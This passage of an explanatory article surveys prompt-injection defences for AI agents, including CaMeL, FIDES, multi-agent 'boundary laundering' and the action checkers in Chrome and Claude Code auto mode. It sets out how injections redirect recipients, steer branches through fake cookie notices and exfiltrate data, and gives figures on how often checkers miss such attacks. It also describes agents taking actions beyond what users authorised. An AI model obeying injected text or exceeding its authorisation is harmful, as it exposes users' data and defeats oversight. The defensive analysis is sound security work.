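The email may hijack the canary in step 5 and fill the summary with instructions, but the planner reads only the names $VAR1 and $VAR2. Willison warns against the more common approach, chaining, in which one model's output becomes part of the next model's prompt. Schema Strict uses chaining, with checks between the models.

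The summary does reach the user, and a hijacked canary could use it to persuade them to copy private data into a website. Willison generally doubts AI detectors, but he thinks a model that warns users about such messages might be worthwhile because a false warning does little harm. The pattern also gives no protection if the user pastes untrusted text into their own request, since the planner trusts the whole request.

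A planner that can't read the text can't choose its next step based on what the text says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner has to learn something about the list to know which tools to use.

### CaMeL: a fixed program and rules about data

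Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified another gap in the Dual LLM pattern in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the gap with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner chooses the right steps, but the canary has to extract the address. An injection in the notes can make the canary return the attacker's address, and the document then goes to the attacker even though the planner never read the injection.

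CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a program, which the planner writes in advance, and rules about where data may go. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. The planner sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.
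2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches labels called capabilities to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. In this example, the policy allows known, trusted recipients and requires the user's approval for anyone else.

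The outcome depends on what the canary returns:

| What happens when the canary reads the email | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| It returns Bob's address, which is on the trusted list | Sends the reminder |
| It returns Bob's address, which is new | Asks the user |
| An injection makes it return the attacker's address | Asks the user |
| An injection makes it return another trusted person's address | Sends the reminder to the wrong person |
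| An injection tells it to forward the whole mailbox | Does not forward anything, because the program has no such step |

Since CaMeL doesn't rely on the canary resisting attacks, the canary can be a small, cheap model. It could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the planner would never receive the user's emails.

Asking the user is a weak safeguard if the user approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users can become fatigued in this way and that somebody has to write and maintain the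 policies.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) moves some of the checks to before the program runs. It maps all the program's possible paths and tests each one against the rules. One rule forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. A program that breaks this rule fails before any tool runs, and the planner receives the failing path as feedback so it can try again. The check can reject some safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether an address is on a list, still have to be checked when the program runs.

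### What CaMeL costs

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test MELON. Their main model was GPT-4o. They took CaMeL's figures from its developers because they could not fully reproduce them. Their own defence, the sanitizer, is a model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool's output and passes the remaining text to the agent.

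| | No defence | CaMeL | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% | 69.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack, but about as many under attack, because the injections disrupted the undefended agent's work. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

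The sanitizer let the agent complete more tasks than CaMeL did and stopped as many attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that injections won't be passed on. It is a reader canary that sends free text straight to the main model, so an injection that hijacks it could make it pass on instructions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, since such a simple defence stops them all. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show whether a system blocks a route entirely or only withstood these attacks.

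CaMeL's usefulness also depends on how developers set it up. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code, adapted to a common test system. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system in that paper, completed 59.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger planner is probably better at writing a complete program before seeing any data.

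### False data in an allowed action

CaMeL mainly guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls follow a program determined only by trusted information. An injection can't add a step to that program, but it can still change the values the program uses. If the program includes the rule "if the invoice is urgent, pay it now", a hijacked canary can decide whether the invoice is paid now.

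The policies are meant to limit that damage. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a related system called FIDES, whose planner chooses one step at a time and can ask to inspect stored text. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, FIDES and every other planner they tested allowed practical attacks.

Policies are hard to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A tool that sends email has a clear meaning, but a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote the whole plan before seeing the screen. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' usual performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer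 tasks.

Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own system with what they call branch steering. Many of the plans include a branch for closing a cookie notice. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can make the canary return the advertisement's position on the screen, and the agent then clicks through to the attacker's website. Every action is in the plan, so control-flow integrity holds. They tested two safeguards, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having another model confirm the canary's answer, but designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in each. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a newer defence that also restricts what the agent may do within each branch.

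Tracking where data came from also fails to stop some indirect leaks. Suppose an agent emails one clinic if a patient's test is positive and another if it is negative. Neither email mentions the result, but anyone who sees which clinic received one can infer the result. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee, along with clues from timing or the size of network messages, because preventing them would rule out too many useful tasks.

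Ordinary software can check values such as amounts and account numbers, as well as where they came from. O'Reilly's *beyond prompt injection* recommends that an extracted value never be enough on its own to authorise an action. The software should compare it with fixed limits and with records that the attacker can't change. For example, if an invoice gives a new bank account, the software can compare it with the account on file for that supplier. The canary may still report a false number, but the payment goes ahead only if the number matches the record.

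### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Non-propagation can fail between agents even if every agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents: a coordinator that gives work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

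The planners of the coordinator and the database agent never received this text. But the coordinator's program put the summary in a written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner processed the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent labels as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next.

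They also prove that the problem is general. If a user can ask any agent to run any of its tools and to pass one tool's result to another, then every team of two or more agents with an untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into a written instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter does not allow the instruction to contain anything derived from a tool's output. The receiving planner reads the instruction, while its program handles the values without showing them to the planner. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setup:

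| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent used CaMeL separately, roughly nine attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering. The attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, so the small number doesn't mean that the gap is unimportant. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

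Commercial agents have the same problem when they delegate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks a task before handing it over, and reviews the subagent's actions before returning its results. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning but still passes the results on. The main agent can then read any injection they contain, so this arrangement does not guarantee that an injection will stop at the subagent.

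### How much can a reader's answer carry?

A planner that needs to know something about the text can receive a restricted answer instead of the text itself. If the canary must choose one of *n* fixed answers, an attacker who controls it completely can pass on at most

log₂ *n* bits

per answer. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The table gives upper limits for several kinds of output.

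| Output | Possible values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three words | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A date within one century | 36,525 | 15.2 bits |
| A 32-bit whole number | About 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| An email address with 20 free letters or digits | 36²⁰ | 103 bits |
| A summary of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | 3,322 bits |

Most possible summaries would be nonsense, so the real capacity of free text is lower than the table suggests, but it is still more than enough for an instruction.

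*L3M* (2026) describes a canary that can pass on very little information. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to know whether a web page reports a fault in a particular component. A separate model reads the page and answers with one of three words, so each call passes on at most log₂ 3 bits, provided the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more. If the planner can also tell that a call failed, there are four possible outcomes and the limit rises to 2 bits. The protection is lost if the agent opens the page itself.

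The limit applies to each answer, so the total capacity grows with the number of answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry up to 20 bits, enough to select one of about a million sequences. Each answer can only affect a choice the planner has offered, but a planner that keeps asking questions gives the attacker many such choices.

FIDES includes capacity in its security labels. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not untrusted free text, influence an important action.

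*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also lets the canary send whole numbers to the planner. Without an upper limit, a whole number can encode text of any length, so the channel's safety depends on the planner treating the number as a quantity rather than decoding it. A developer can avoid relying on this by setting a range.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies similar restrictions to web browsing. The software hides untrusted parts of a page from the agent. The agent can ask a quarantined model about them, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. In the experiments, the agent could also receive free text if the user approved it first. This exception removes the limit on what the quarantined model can pass on, and Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to expect users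 to check the text carefully before approving it.

Capacity measures how many different things an attacker can make the canary communicate, not how much harm they can do. A single bit that means "pay this invoice" can be more useful to an attacker than a long summary that the planner never reads. But if the canary can only choose from a short list of answers, a developer can test what the agent does after each one.

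### Checking the action without reading the text

The opposite arrangement lets the main model read the untrusted text but hides it from the model that checks the main model's actions. Google described such a checker for Chrome in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it.

Chrome's planner reads web pages and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives information about the action but no unfiltered text from the page. If the critic rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

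A web page therefore can't hijack the critic directly, but it can still hijack the planner, which chooses the actions the critic judges. The attacker needs a harmful action that looks like part of the user's task. If the user wants a shirt, for example, buying one from a fraudulent shop may look reasonable to a critic that can't read the shop's page.

Google uses other defenses alongside the critic. Chrome is designed to limit which websites an agent can read and which it can act on during a task, although the first version used a simpler rule that did not distinguish reading from acting. The agent is also supposed to ask the user before making purchases or payments or sending messages. Google published no figures for how often the critic stops a hijacked planner.

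Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar checker, and Anthropic has published more about it. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls, where injections usually arrive. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, so that a hijacked agent can't argue that a dangerous action is safe. In tests on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the checker did worse when it also received the explanations and results. A version that saw only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

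Without the tool results, the checker can't determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it invented. CaMeL records where each value came from, but its policies need a clear definition of what is allowed. Anthropic's checker can interpret a vague request, but it makes mistakes.

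In Anthropic's first published tests, the complete checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. In most of the real cases it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Apollo Research later inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The checker's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it, and part of that improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

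Neither set of tests measures how often an injection hijacks the agent and then gets past the checker. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test that with 72 scenarios, each run ten times per model. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Attacks that succeeded | Without action checks | With action checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
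| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about Anthropic's checker, because the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents only about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex figures are more informative about automatic review. Successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42, so review missed roughly three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of its review mode shortly afterwards, which may do better.

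Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that in August 2026 a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 10 of 15 runs. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that the zero success rate in the 72 scenarios did not extend to attacks outside them.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. It had reason to prefer the checker to manual approval, because auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers rejected 13.6% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
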